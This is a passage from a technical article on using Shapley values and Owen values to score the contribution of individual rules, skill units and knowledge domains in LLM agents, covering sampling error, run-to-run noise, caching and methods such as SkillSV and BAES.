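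A rule can also serve a purpose that task success doesn't measure. *TellOnce* (2026) tested coding agents that had learned rules from users' corrections. Giving an agent only the rules relevant to its current task, instead of all of them, reduced violations of the users' preferences by 1.0 to 4.8 percentage points in all six settings, while task scores differed by at most 0.6 points. The irrelevant rules look almost harmless when the payoff is task success, but a payoff that counts violations shows their harm. Scoring a mixed set of rules may therefore require several payoffs, and it's better to report them separately than to combine them into one number.

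### What stands in for an absent rule

The obvious way to remove a rule is to delete its text, but this also shortens the prompt and can make other sentences unclear. The low-scoring sentence in the offer-letter skill starts with "This happens due to spell-check", so without the text before it, a reader can't tell what "this" refers to. Its low score may come partly from runs in which that earlier text had been deleted.

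A placeholder marks where text was removed but adds text of its own. Mohammadi replaces absent words with underscores and warns that a model can respond strongly to a line of them. Lauziere and colleagues included a single underscore among their seven texts. It lowered GPT-OSS-20B's payoff by 0.231, or about 0.05 in probability, but had no discernible effect on Mistral-7B.

One could also replace a rule with a random one. This tests whether the rule's content matters, whereas deleting the rule only tests whether it is better than nothing. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study of coding agents in which randomly sampled rules performed about as well as rules that people had selected. If that holds, a selected rule could score well compared with deletion but near zero compared with a random rule.

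Running a model with most of its prompt missing causes a further problem, which affects how to read Mohammadi's main finding. That finding, which an earlier version of the study, *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*, called "token noise", is that words carrying little information have a disproportionate influence on a model's decisions. In the 2026 version, the two prices and two travel times received only 11.2% of the credit for the answer that Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, gave to the flight question above. The "B." at the end of the instruction to answer with A or B received the largest single score.

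Some of this sensitivity is real: inserting four invisible characters after the question raised the model's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, and that comparison involves no averaging over subsets. But the low share does not mean that the model ignores prices. On the ten flight questions where one flight was better in one respect and no worse in the other, all four models in the study chose the better flight every time. Removing any single price or travel time from the complete question changed Muse Glimmer's log-odds by 1.50 to 2.31, while the Shapley values of these four players were at most 0.37 in absolute value.

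The gap arises because the Shapley formula gives every coalition size the same total weight. In about half of the orders, a price is added while most of the other words are still underscores, and "$200" in a row of underscores is little help in choosing a flight. Rules are more self-contained than words, so the effect should be weaker for them. But the score for one rule in a file of 50 still averages over agents with only two or three rules, which nobody would deploy.

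Mohammadi repeated the flight questions on Qwen 3.8 27B, deleting absent words or replacing them with random tokens instead of using the original placeholder, and also tried other payoff scales. The median share of the prices and travel times stayed between 16.4% and 24.6%, a far smaller range than regrouping the players produced.

Mohammadi also describes a way to avoid broken prompts by treating edits as the players. Each edit replaces one wording with another, such as "costs" with "is priced at", so every coalition is a complete question. One could apply this to rules by treating the change from each rule's previous version to its current one as an edit. The scores would then show how much of the revision's effect to attribute to each change, which developers often want to know after an update.

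### SkillSV and documents that hold together

Li and colleagues deal with broken prompts by not running them. Their method, SkillSV, first converts a skill into three things without using a language model:

- Units, which are the players. List items and separate files, such as scripts, are units. Headings are not, and a heading stays in the document as long as anything under it does.
- Dependencies, which record that one unit needs another. A unit that links to a file needs that file, code that uses a variable needs the unit that defines it, and rows of a table need the unit with the table's header.
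- A hierarchy, which records the sections of the document.

A subset of units is valid only if it contains everything that its members need. SkillSV adds units one at a time in random orders, as in the ordinary Shapley value, but uses only orders in which every partial document is valid. Where the dependencies allow this, it adds the units of a section one after another, so that it doesn't score a rule among fragments of other sections. SkillSV never rewrites the remaining text to repair an invalid subset, because the score would then measure the effect of the rewriting as well as the removal.

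These restrictions change what the scores mean. Suppose unit X defines a variable, unit Y uses it, and the agent succeeds only with both. X comes before Y in every valid order. Adding X alone doesn't help, so X scores 0, and adding Y then makes the agent succeed, so Y scores 1. The ordinary Shapley value also counts the order with Y first, where the agent fails until X is added, so each unit scores 1/2. A low SkillSV score therefore doesn't always mean that a unit is safe to delete, since deleting X would force Y out too.

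The scores also depend on how often SkillSV samples each valid order. With a third unit, Z, that has no dependencies, the valid orders are XYZ, XZY and ZXY. SkillSV picks at random among the units it can add next, so it starts with Z half of the time. ZXY therefore has a probability of 1/2, and the other two orders have 1/4 each. Li and colleagues accept this and treat the sampling procedure as part of the definition of the score.

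Their other addition separates a rule's content from its length. SkillSV can run each partial document in two ways: it either deletes the absent units or replaces them with neutral text of the same length. Write $\phi_{\text{del}}$ for a unit's score with deletion and $\phi_{\text{pad}}$ for its score with padding. Then

$$\text{content value} = \phi_{\text{pad}}, \qquad \text{net effect} = \phi_{\text{del}}, \qquad \text{context cost} = \phi_{\text{pad}} - \phi_{\text{del}}.$$

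With padding, adding a unit changes only the document's content, while with deletion it also changes the length. If a long rule has a content value of 0.06 and a net effect of 0.01, its length takes away 0.05. Deleting the rule would gain nothing, but a shorter version might keep most of the 0.06 and lose less to length. This reading assumes that padding affects the agent only through its length, and the results with a single underscore show that this may not hold.

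Running all of this is expensive. For a skill with 50 units, 10 random orders and 40 tasks, Li and colleagues calculate

$$2 \times 10 \times 51 \times 40 = 40{,}800$$

agent runs: two ways of handling absent units, ten orders, 51 partial documents per order (from the empty document to the complete one), and 40 tasks for each document. They save runs by using only eight tasks per order, the same eight for every document in that order, and by stopping once a partial document scores about as well as the full skill. If a fifth of the intermediate documents still need a run, their cost formula gives 1,856 runs. The resulting scores are estimates with sampling error.

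### What SkillSV found

Li and colleagues tested SkillSV with GPT-5.5 on four benchmarks: multiple-choice mathematics (LiveMath), questions about office documents (OfficeQA), spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench) and household tasks in a simulated environment (ALFWorld). Automatic optimisers had written the skills. After scoring the units, they gave each skill and its scores to an editor instructed to shorten or delete weak content, then tested the edited skill on new tasks.

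| Benchmark | Units | Score without the skill | Score with the skill | Tokens kept after editing | Change in score after editing (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveMath | 16 | 48.3 | 65.0 | 96% | -4.8 (-14.5 to +4.8) |
| OfficeQA | 25 | 51.2 | 69.8 | 80% | +1.2 (-7.0 to +9.3) |
| SpreadsheetBench | 49 | 27.5 | 78.7 | 57% | 0.0 (-5.0 to +5.0) |
| ALFWorld | 48 | 88.3 | 96.7 | 42% | -1.6 (-9.4 to +4.7) |

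The spreadsheet result is the most convincing, because the skill raised the score by 51.2 points and the edited version kept this gain, give or take five points, with little more than half of the text. Li and colleagues overstate their results when they call the compression lossless on all four benchmarks. On ALFWorld the skill had gained only 8.3 points, and the interval includes the loss of the entire gain. On LiveMath the skill may have lost most of its benefit, even though the editor removed just 4% of the text. The table also doesn't include the same editor working without the scores, so it can't show how much the scores contributed.

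The pruning test is a better comparison. The researchers removed units one at a time, lowest score first, and measured performance on new tasks as the skill shrank. The area under the resulting curve was 0.026 larger with SkillSV than with leave-one-out, 0.049 larger than with a language model's ranking, and 0.082 larger than with a random order. All three differences were statistically significant, though the advantage over leave-one-out was small.

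Li and colleagues also checked whether the scores add up to the measured gain from the skill's content, and the totals were between 0.95 and 1.04 times that gain. This check confirms that the sampled tasks were representative and that stopping early did little harm, but it can't show whether the right units got the credit. Along any single order, the marginal effects add up to the difference between the last document and the first, however the credit is divided among the units.

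Leave-one-out failed the same check badly. For the spreadsheet skill, its scores added up to -0.500, while the measured gain was +0.500. Leave-one-out scores don't have to add up to the gain, though. The totals for all four benchmarks are also multiples of 0.125, which suggests that the agent ran on only eight tasks for each removal, so noise may explain part of the failure.

Tests on artificial skills, whose units had known roles, give stronger evidence that SkillSV credits the right units. These skills included two units that duplicate each other, two that work only together, one that is harmful and one that has no effect. SkillSV recovered all of these roles. It also found a redundant pair in the real spreadsheet skill, where removing either unit barely changed the score but removing both clearly lowered it.

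The split between content and length has much less support. The researchers ran the padded documents for only one of the four skills, OfficeQA, so they did not measure the effect of length for the other three. On OfficeQA, the effects of length were considerably smaller than the deletion scores.

### Removing a route instead of a sentence

Removing a rule from the prompt may not remove the behaviour it asks for. The model may have learned that behaviour in training, or another rule may imply it. A low score then means that this agent doesn't need the rule in its prompt, even if the behaviour is essential.

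Removing a routing rule changes which parts of the agent run. Without the rule for medical questions, the agent never calls the medical expert, so no medical answer reaches the merge step. The rule's SHAP score therefore also depends on the expert, the expert's prompt and what later steps do with the answer. A sensible routing rule can get a low score because the expert's prompt is badly written.

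The two kinds of rule also differ when their condition doesn't apply. If a gate in ordinary code checks only the question's topic, it stays closed for an off-topic question, such as one about tax law, whichever other rules are in place. Its Shapley value for that question is therefore exactly zero, which you can tell without running the agent. The same rule written into a prompt can still affect the output because the model reads it, as with the irrelevant rules in *TellOnce*.

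Removing a routing rule also requires deciding where its tasks go. Suppose a medical expert answers 70% of medical questions correctly, a general model would answer 60% correctly, and the medical rule is the only player in the game. If the questions go to the general model when the rule is absent, the rule scores 0.1. If the agent returns nothing instead, the rule scores 0.7. Most of the 0.7 comes from having any model answer at all, rather than from choosing the medical expert.

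*HiveMind* (2025), which scores cooperating agents, gives a payoff of zero to every subset that can't produce an output. This saves runs, but it also rewards an agent for being a necessary link, however well it does its job. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes that deleting an intermediate agent stops some pipelines from working. Liu and colleagues give the same warning about skills. When each step needs the one before it, a high Shapley value may reflect "structural necessity rather than step usefulness".

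Other systems keep running but misroute the task. In *OpenGame* (2026), an agent that writes computer games first classifies each game to choose a suitable template. When the researchers switched this step off, the agent built some games from the wrong type of template. The loss in quality measures the value of classification relative to what the agent does without it, so a better default template would have made the step look less valuable.

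In XAgents, a removed rule might come back. The domain analyst writes new rules for each subtask, so an experimenter who wants to score the History rule has to save the analyst's list and delete the rule from the saved copy. Even then, in the 2025 version, if the answer without the History expert is poor, the global rule can send the subtask back to the analyst, which may write the History rule again. The experimenter would then count the run as one without the rule, even though the History expert helped produce the answer.

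## Estimating scores from few and noisy runs

An agent with $n$ rules has $2^n$ subsets of rules, and each subset needs at least one run. Ten rules give 1,024 subsets, 20 give about a million, and 50 give more than $10^{15}$. Liu and colleagues could run every subset only because their skill files had 9 to 11 blocks. With more rules, an experimenter has to choose which subsets to run, and also has to account for an agent that may succeed on one run and fail on the next with the same rules.

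### Sampling random orders

A rule's Shapley value is its average marginal effect over all orders in which the rules can be added, so we can estimate it by averaging over a random sample of orders. For each sampled order, the experimenter runs the agent without any rules, then adds the rules one at a time and runs the agent again after each addition. The change in payoff after each addition is that rule's marginal effect, so $n+1$ runs yield one marginal effect for each of the $n$ rules. With 50 rules and 100 orders, this takes 5,100 runs per task.

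The estimate is unbiased (right on average), and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, as *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) explains. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many orders. Mann and Shapley used this method in 1960 to analyse voting in the US electoral college.

In the agent with a medical rule M, a legal rule L and a style rule S, M and L each raise the probability of a correct answer by 0.5 if added before the other and by 0.1 if added after. Across random orders, these effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, so the standard error of M's score after 100 orders is 0.02. With only three orders, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the same one of these two rules comes before the other every time, which gives them scores of 0.5 and 0.1 instead of 0.3 each.

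Pairing each sampled order with its reverse improves the estimate with little extra compute. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this when scoring the steps of a failed agent run. If M comes before L in one order, it comes after L in the other, so in this example every pair of orders gives M and L exactly 0.3 each. With more complicated interactions, the errors only partly cancel.

How many orders are enough depends on how much a rule's effect varies. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) derives the required number from the range or the variance of the marginal effects. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses Shapley values to drop passages from a model's context, has a bound that also allows for errors in the payoffs. With $m$ sampled orders, it holds for all $n$ players at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

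$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \le B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{m}} + 2\varepsilon.$$

Here $B$ is a bound on the size of a marginal effect and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in any payoff. For ten rules with exact payoffs between 0 and 1, reducing the bound to 0.05 at 95% confidence takes about 4,800 orders. Evaluating all 1,024 subsets would take fewer runs.

Actual errors are usually much smaller than this worst case. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which scores the inputs of models that control robots, compared sampled scores with exact ones in simulated games with random outcomes. With 128 sampled orders, the mean error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact scores was above 0.89 in all three types of game. But the term $2\varepsilon$ in the bound doesn't depend on $m$, so sampling more orders doesn't reduce errors in the payoffs.

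### Agents that answer differently each time

For agents, those errors can be large. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran 12 coding-agent set-ups ten times each on the same 500 software tasks. Within a set-up, the highest and lowest of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most probable next token, because rounding and request batching on the servers still differ from run to run.

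Small differences between runs grow as an agent works. In one example, two runs on the same task at temperature 0 were identical for the first 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then wrote "Let me search", looked in a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it wrote "Let me check", searched the whole directory and succeeded.

In the example with M, L and S, suppose each payoff comes from a single run, scored 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The variance of M's marginal effect in one order is then 0.41, with 0.04 coming from the order and 0.37 from the randomness of the two runs. After 100 orders, or 400 runs, the standard error of M's score is 0.064, about three times as large as with exact payoffs. S has no effect, but its score has a standard error of 0.059, so it could easily come out at 0.06 or -0.06. Running each of the eight subsets 50 times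 and applying the exact formula also takes 400 runs, but it would reduce M's standard error to 0.045. Sampling orders is better only when there are too many subsets to run them all.

SkillSV runs all subsets in an order on the same tasks, which removes differences in task difficulty but not the agent's own randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with typical noise, detecting a two-point difference between two agents takes about 9 runs of the benchmark per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. In the spreadsheet skill that Li and colleagues scored, 49 units share a gain of about 50 points, or about one point each on average. If the noise were similar, detecting the effect of removing one such unit would take 36,000 agent runs (36 runs of 500 tasks, with and without the unit). The comparison is rough because the tasks are of different kinds, but it suggests that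 many small scores in published rankings are indistinguishable from zero.

### Fresh runs and stored answers

Random payoffs also affect the axioms, as Naudot and colleagues show in their analysis of llmSHAP. With two rules, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})],$$

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12[v(\{2\}) - v(\emptyset)] + \tfrac12[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})].$$

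When we add the two rules' Shapley values, $v(\{1\})$ and $v(\{2\})$ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and leave $v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)$, as efficiency requires. But if a program reruns the agent for every term, the agent might succeed with rule 1 alone in the first calculation and fail in the second. The two payoffs then no longer cancel, and the total is off by 1/2.

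The scores still add up correctly on average over many repetitions, so this error is noise, not bias. It doesn't arise within a sampled order, where each run counts toward the scores of both the rule before it and the rule after it.

Naudot and colleagues analyse caching as a remedy. The program runs each subset once, stores the payoff and reuses it wherever that subset appears. This restores efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property. With ten features, caching also reduces the number of model calls from 10,240 to 1,024.

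However, a stored payoff may come from an unrepresentative run. If the agent fails half the time with rule 1 alone and the one stored run happened to succeed, that payoff is 0.5 too high. Rule 1's score is then 0.25 too high and rule 2's is 0.25 too low, but they still add up to the correct total, so checking the total can't reveal the error. Naudot and colleagues acknowledge that caching can make the model look "less stochastic" than it is in use.

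Shah doesn't cache payoffs between orders, on the grounds that this would "report false confidence". If every order reuses the same stored payoffs, sampling more orders narrows an interval based on the variation between orders, but the interval closes in on the Shapley value of the stored payoffs, including any chance errors in them. The sampling guarantee in *MeClear* (2026), which scores the memories of long-running agents, has this limit because it treats the measured payoffs as fixed.

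Running each subset several times and storing both the average and the individual results preserves the axioms and gives an interval that reflects the noise between runs. The formula uses the stored averages, and the spread of the individual results shows how uncertain those averages are. Recomputing an average each time it is needed would not guarantee efficiency, because two fresh averages for the same subset will still differ slightly.

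### What the cheaper variants lose

Even with a cache, the number of subsets doubles with each new feature. Naudot and colleagues therefore also consider leave-one-out and a sliding window. The sliding window method computes Shapley values among a few neighbouring features while the others stay in the prompt. The window moves along the prompt one feature at a time, and each feature's score is its average over the windows that contain it. With ten features and a window of three, this takes at most 64 subsets instead of 1,024. A window of one is the same as leave-one-out, and a window as wide as the prompt gives the full Shapley value.

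| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, fresh runs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, cached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

The "Yes" entries for symmetry and null players apply only if the measured payoffs are equal in every comparison. In a noisy agent, two rules with identical effects will rarely produce identical results, and a rule that does nothing will rarely leave every measured payoff unchanged. Even the cached version guarantees a score of zero only for a rule that made no difference to the payoffs in the stored runs.

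The window loses symmetry because a feature's score depends on its neighbours. Naudot and colleagues prove this with a game of four features, *a* to *d*, in which the payoff is 1 for {*a*, *b*} and for {*b*, *c*}, 2 for all four and 0 otherwise. Features *a* and *c* are interchangeable. With a window of two, their algorithm gives *a* a score of 1 and *c* a score of 0.75, and the four scores add up to 3.25 instead of 2. (They print a total of 1.25, because their calculation drops the features outside the window, which the algorithm keeps. Both axioms fail either way.)

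The practical danger for a file of rules is duplication. If two rules have the same effect but are at opposite ends of the file, no small window contains both. Each rule's score then comes only from runs where the other is present, so both score zero, as with leave-one-out. Moving the rules next to each other would change their scores, even if the agent behaved the same.

Naudot and colleagues tested the variants on questions that list 4 to 10 of a patient's symptoms and ask for the most likely disease, with each symptom as a feature. The model was gpt-4.1-mini at a temperature of 0.2, and the payoff was the similarity between an answer and the answer to the full list. They used the Shapley values from fresh runs as the standard and compared each variant's scores with them by cosine similarity. The cached version agreed with the standard most consistently, leave-one-out's agreement fluctuated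 with the number of symptoms, and a window of three was in between. Running time grew exponentially with the number of symptoms for the fresh and cached versions, and roughly linearly for the other two.

This supports caching as a way to save calls, but it is weak evidence about accuracy, because the standard was itself a noisy estimate and cosine similarity ignores the size of the scores. For the agent with M, L and S, the leave-one-out scores are a third of the Shapley values, yet the cosine similarity is 1.

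### DG-Mem and the subsets nobody ran

Wang and colleagues use Shapley values to rank the IF-THEN rules that their agent retrieves from memory. Their system, DG-Mem, has two to four rules for each category of problem. These rules are the players, and the payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For each training problem, the system runs the model with no rules, with all of the category's rules, and with a random selection of the other subsets. A rule's average score over the training problems counts for 20% of its retrieval ranking, and its similarity to the new problem counts for 80%.

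With Gemini-3-Flash, the only model on which the researchers tested this component separately, the Shapley scores raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on MathVista, 0.7 on MMMU and 2.1 on MMMU-Pro. These benchmarks consist of questions about images, and the test sets had 250, 262 and 432 problems, so the gains amount to one or two problems, two problems and nine problems. The gain of nine would be significant under the usual paired test only if the two versions got different results on at most 21 of the 432 problems. The baseline used retrieval by similarity alone, so the comparison can't show whether Shapley values work better than a simpler record of each rule's success.

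The researchers warn that identical prompts can produce different answers. If a rule has a small effect, its score, and even the sign of that score, may therefore come from answers that changed for unrelated reasons. They rely on averaging over many problems, and suggest that a majority vote over several runs would help further but require more model calls.

A further source of error would exist even if the model were perfectly consistent. The system counts any subset it didn't run as a payoff of 0, as though the model had tried the problem and failed. Suppose a category has two useless rules, A and B, and the model always gets the answer right. The system runs the model with no rules, with both rules and with A alone, but not with B alone:

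| Rules in the prompt | True payoff | Payoff in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 (not run) |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

The scores are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12(1-1) + \tfrac12(1-0) = +0.5, \qquad \phi_B = \tfrac12(0-1) + \tfrac12(1-1) = -0.5.$$

A seems to prevent a failure, and B seems to cause it, but the failure never happened. The scores add up to zero, which is the correct total, so checking for efficiency doesn't reveal the mistake.

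Averaging over problems helps because DG-Mem draws the subsets at random for each problem. If it omits A alone as often as B alone, each rule gets +0.5 half of the time and -0.5 the other half, and the averages approach zero. The standard error falls slowly, from 0.1 after 25 problems to 0.05 after 100, so a category with few training problems can still have a large difference between its rules' scores by chance.

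If the rules do have effects, averaging restores their order but not their values. Let $q$ be the probability that the system runs any given subset between the empty and the full one, and $K$ the number of rules in the category. By linearity, the expected score is

$$E[\hat\phi_i] = q\,\phi_i + (1-q)\,\frac{v(N)-v(\emptyset)}{K}.$$

Each score moves towards an equal share of the total, and the differences between rules shrink by the factor $q$. This does little harm within a category, because DG-Mem rescales the scores so that the best rule gets 1 and the worst gets 0. But the rescaling also magnifies noise. For example, it turns two useless rules' average scores of 0.01 and -0.01 into 1 and 0.

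Averaging doesn't help if the same subset is missing every time, for instance because the agent crashes whenever a certain rule is absent. The simplest solution is to run every subset, which takes only 4 to 16 runs per problem with two to four rules. Wang and colleagues note that the scores are exact when every subset is run, but they don't state how many subsets they ran.

### SkillShapley and the choice of the next subset

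Liu and colleagues avoided missing payoffs by running every subset of blocks in their three short skills, which gave them a reference for methods that need fewer runs. They first compared the exact Shapley values with leave-one-out and with the score of each block on its own. Both alternatives produced many ties, while the Shapley values separated the blocks. The ties were unavoidable because each payoff was the share of three tasks solved, so it could only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and leave-one-out could assign at most four different scores to 9 or more blocks. Testing on more tasks would also have separated the blocks.

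The researchers then removed the top-ranked blocks one after another, and success fell fastest when they followed the Shapley ranking. But they measured success as the average over all subsets without the removed blocks, which resembles the average that defines the Shapley value. They also calculated this average from the same runs as the scores. A developer who deletes one block from the full skill cares about only one of those subsets, the one with every other block, so the test doesn't settle which ranking is better for that purpose.

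An "exact" score here uses every subset, but the payoffs can still be noisy, even though the researchers set the temperature to 0. If each agent run had an independent 10% chance of an unusual result, the standard error of an exact score would be about 0.037 for the offer-letter skill, which has ten blocks. The spell-checking sentence's score of -0.0194 is smaller in size than that error, so the sentence could easily be harmless or even useful. The scheduling code's score of 0.1155 is 2.75 times the corresponding standard error of 0.042, so its effect is probably real.

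In a ten-block skill, four payoffs contribute 86% of the noise variance in a block's score: those of the empty skill, the block alone, the skill without that block and the full skill. The formula weights each of these payoffs by 1/10, but weights the payoffs of medium-sized subsets by as little as 1/1,260. The skill has 22 subsets of these four kinds, and repeating them until each has ten runs per task would increase the total number of runs by 19% and cut the standard error by more than half.

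For longer skills, Liu and colleagues developed an adaptive method called BAES (Boundary-Adaptive Edge Shapley). It uses an equivalent form of the Shapley formula that groups each block's marginal effects by the number of other blocks present, averages within each group, and then averages the groups. The method starts with the same four kinds of subset (empty, full, single blocks, all but one). It then repeatedly chooses a new subset that differs by one block from many subsets it has already run, because comparing it with each one yields another marginal effect. In a test with ten blocks, 99 subsets yielded 206 comparisons, against 130 when the researchers sampled random orders.

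The method also gives priority to groups whose effects vary a lot or have few observations, and to subsets next to ones where the agent failed. A neighbour that solved none of the three tasks counts four times as much as one that solved all of them. This directs runs to contexts where blocks matter, but it biases the estimates. Suppose a block raises the payoff by 0.6 in half of the contexts in a group, where the agent otherwise fails, and has no effect in the other half. Its true average is 0.3. If three quarters of the comparisons come from the failing contexts, the estimate is 0.45, and more runs in the same proportions won't correct it. If a group has no observations, the method uses the average for other blocks at the same subset size. Liu and colleagues describe the result as a "biased approximation for ranking recovery".

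They allowed BAES $3n^2$ subsets for a skill with $n$ blocks:

| Skill | Blocks | All subsets | Budget for BAES | Share of subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory scheduling | 9 | 512 | 243 | 47% |
| Offer letters | 10 | 1,024 | 300 | 29% |
| Dialogue parsing | 11 | 2,048 | 363 | 18% |

In their comparison, BAES reached a lower error with fewer subsets than ordinary order sampling, two refinements of it, and a version limited to small subsets. They plot the errors at each budget but don't give the numbers. They measured this advantage on three skills with at most 11 blocks each. At 50 blocks, the same rule would allow 7,500 subsets, each run on several tasks, and there would be no exact values to check the bias against.

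### What to publish with a score

To judge a rule's score of 0.04, readers need to know how many subsets or orders of the rules the experimenters tested, how many times they ran each one and on how many tasks, and whether later calculations reused stored payoffs. For example, "1,000 evaluations" could mean 1,000 subsets with one run each or 20 subsets with 50 runs each.

Each score also needs an interval that covers both the agent's randomness and the choice of orders. The most direct method is to repeat the whole calculation several times with fresh runs and report the mean score with a 95% interval. Because Shapley values are linear, that mean is the score for the average payoff. If full repetitions would take too many runs, one can resample the existing data. Li and colleagues redraw whole orders together with their tasks, because the scores from one order share the same runs and are not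 independent. They call a unit "unresolved" if its interval includes zero, and don't recommend deleting or keeping it. Even then, among 50 useless rules, two or three will have a 95% interval that excludes zero by chance.

Developers often use only the ranking, for example to remove the five lowest rules. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) repeats an evaluation and measures how well the rankings correlate, how often the same item comes first, and how much the top groups overlap. The same measures work for rules, though the overlap of the bottom five is more relevant to pruning than the correlation over the whole list.

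*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2024) describes a test that checks whether the highest-scoring feature truly scores higher than all the others, then compares the next feature with those below it, and stops at the first rank it can't confirm. The result is a statement such as "the top three ranks are correct", with a chosen error rate. A separate test confirms which features belong in the top group, regardless of their order. An experimenter who keeps adding runs until the ordinary test succeeds will exceed the stated error rate, so the paper also provides versions designed for continued sampling. The tests assume unbiased scores, so they can't be applied directly to BAES.

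M and L have the same true score, so any sample that ranks one above the other does so by chance, and more runs will never settle their order. A report should list them as tied.

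## From single rules to knowledge domains and expert agents

A developer with fifty rules may want to know how much a whole domain contributes, for instance all the medical rules together. The simplest approach is to add up the scores of the domain's rules, but the total depends on how many separate rules the domain's content is split into.

### Adding up scores or scoring whole domains

Suppose an agent has rules from two domains, A and B, and the payoff is 1 if any rule is present and 0 if none is. With one rule in each domain, whichever rule is added first contributes the whole payoff, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If three differently worded copies of B's rule then replace the original, the agent has four interchangeable rules, each with a Shapley value of 1/4. The totals become 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. Either domain alone still produces a payoff of 1, so B's lead comes only from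 the copies. Real prompts can also contain such copies. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes repeated or templated instructions as a failure mode of methods that score each part of a prompt by its marginal effect.

One can instead treat each domain as a single player, whose rules are either all present or all absent. A and B then get 1/2 each, however many copies B contains. This also takes far fewer runs. An agent with five domains of ten rules each has 32 subsets of domains, compared with more than $10^{15}$ subsets of rules. But the result doesn't show which rules within a domain matter.

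As with single rules, the scores depend on what counts as one player. If B's three copies become three separate domains, A's score returns to 1/4. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) warn in *Dimensions of Power* that scores from different groupings are therefore not comparable. In XAgents, for example, "Entertainment and Media" and "Arts and Design" are separate domains, and the score of a merged domain need not equal the sum of their scores.

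Naudot and colleagues recommend treating several features as one player only if people would naturally interpret or remove them together. That is sensible for rules too, although some rules fit in two domains. A rule about medical negligence could go under medicine or law, so it's worth checking whether moving it changes the ranking of the domains.

### The Owen value

The Owen value, which the game theorist Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, scores domains and their rules together. Like the Shapley value, it averages marginal effects, but it counts only orders in which the members of each group appear consecutively (*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, 2022).

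In the example, A's rule therefore comes either before all of B's rules or after all of them. In half of the orders it comes first and is credited with the payoff of 1, so its Owen value is 1/2. In the other half, the payoff is credited to whichever of B's three rules comes first. Each of the three comes first equally often, so each has an Owen value of 1/6, and B's total is 1/2.

For the general formula, let rule $i$ belong to domain $D$, and let $m$ be the number of domains. Write $T$ for a set of other domains, $Q_T$ for all the rules in those domains, and $K$ for a subset of $D$ without $i$. Then

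$$\omega_i = \sum_{T}\sum_{K} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(|D|-|K|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(Q_T\cup K\cup\{i\})-v(Q_T\cup K)\bigr].$$

The first fraction is the Shapley weight for a game among domains, and the second is the weight for a game among the rules of $D$. Only $D$ can be partly present, because every other domain is included or excluded as a whole.

The Owen values of a domain's rules add up to the Shapley value that the domain would get as a single player. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) derives this from an equivalent two-step definition of the Owen value, which first scores the domain as a player alongside the other domains and then treats that score as the payoff to be divided among the domain's rules.

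With five domains of ten rules each, the formula needs 81,792 subsets, which is still too many for most agents. One can instead sample orders by shuffling the domains and then the rules within each domain. SkillSV similarly adds the units of a section one after another.

Naudot and colleagues show that the Owen value satisfies efficiency and the null-player axiom but not symmetry, because it can give different scores to interchangeable players in different groups. The one rule in domain A gets 1/2 and each of the three rules in domain B gets 1/6, although all four do the same thing. One can compare rules within a domain, or domains with each other, but the difference in score between a rule in A and a rule in B partly reflects how many rules each domain contains.

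The grouping therefore has to make sense. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) found that common ways of dividing an image into regions violate consistency properties that a hierarchy of groups should have. They changed the regions but kept using the Owen value.

Naudot and colleagues illustrate the choice of method with a small fraud detector. Three of its signals (a location mismatch, a foreign IP address and the use of a VPN) describe where a login comes from. Ordinary Shapley values suit someone who wants to know which single signals affect the detector most. The Owen value first divides the credit between the login evidence and the other signals, then divides the login share among its three signals. If only the total for the login evidence matters, it's enough to score the three signals as one player.

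### Redundancy and synergy

A group can score highly because its members are useful separately or because they work well together, and the score alone doesn't show which. The same is true of single rules.

In the earlier example with a medical rule M and a legal rule L, either rule alone was nearly as good as both. Suppose instead that the agent needs both, so the probability of a correct answer is 0.8 if M and L are both present and 0.2 otherwise. The rule added second now raises the probability by 0.6, and the rule added first doesn't change it. Each rule is second in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are again 0.3 each.

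Yet deleting M would cost the original agent only 0.1 and the new one 0.6. The original rules are largely redundant, while the new ones have synergy: they achieve more together than the sum of their separate effects. The pairwise interaction measures this difference. For rules $i$ and $j$ and a coalition $C$ without them, it is

$$I_{ij}(C) = v(C\cup\{i,j\}) - v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C\cup\{j\}) + v(C).$$

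| Agent | Neither | M only | L only | Both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant rules | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | -0.4 |
| Rules that need each other | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | +0.6 |

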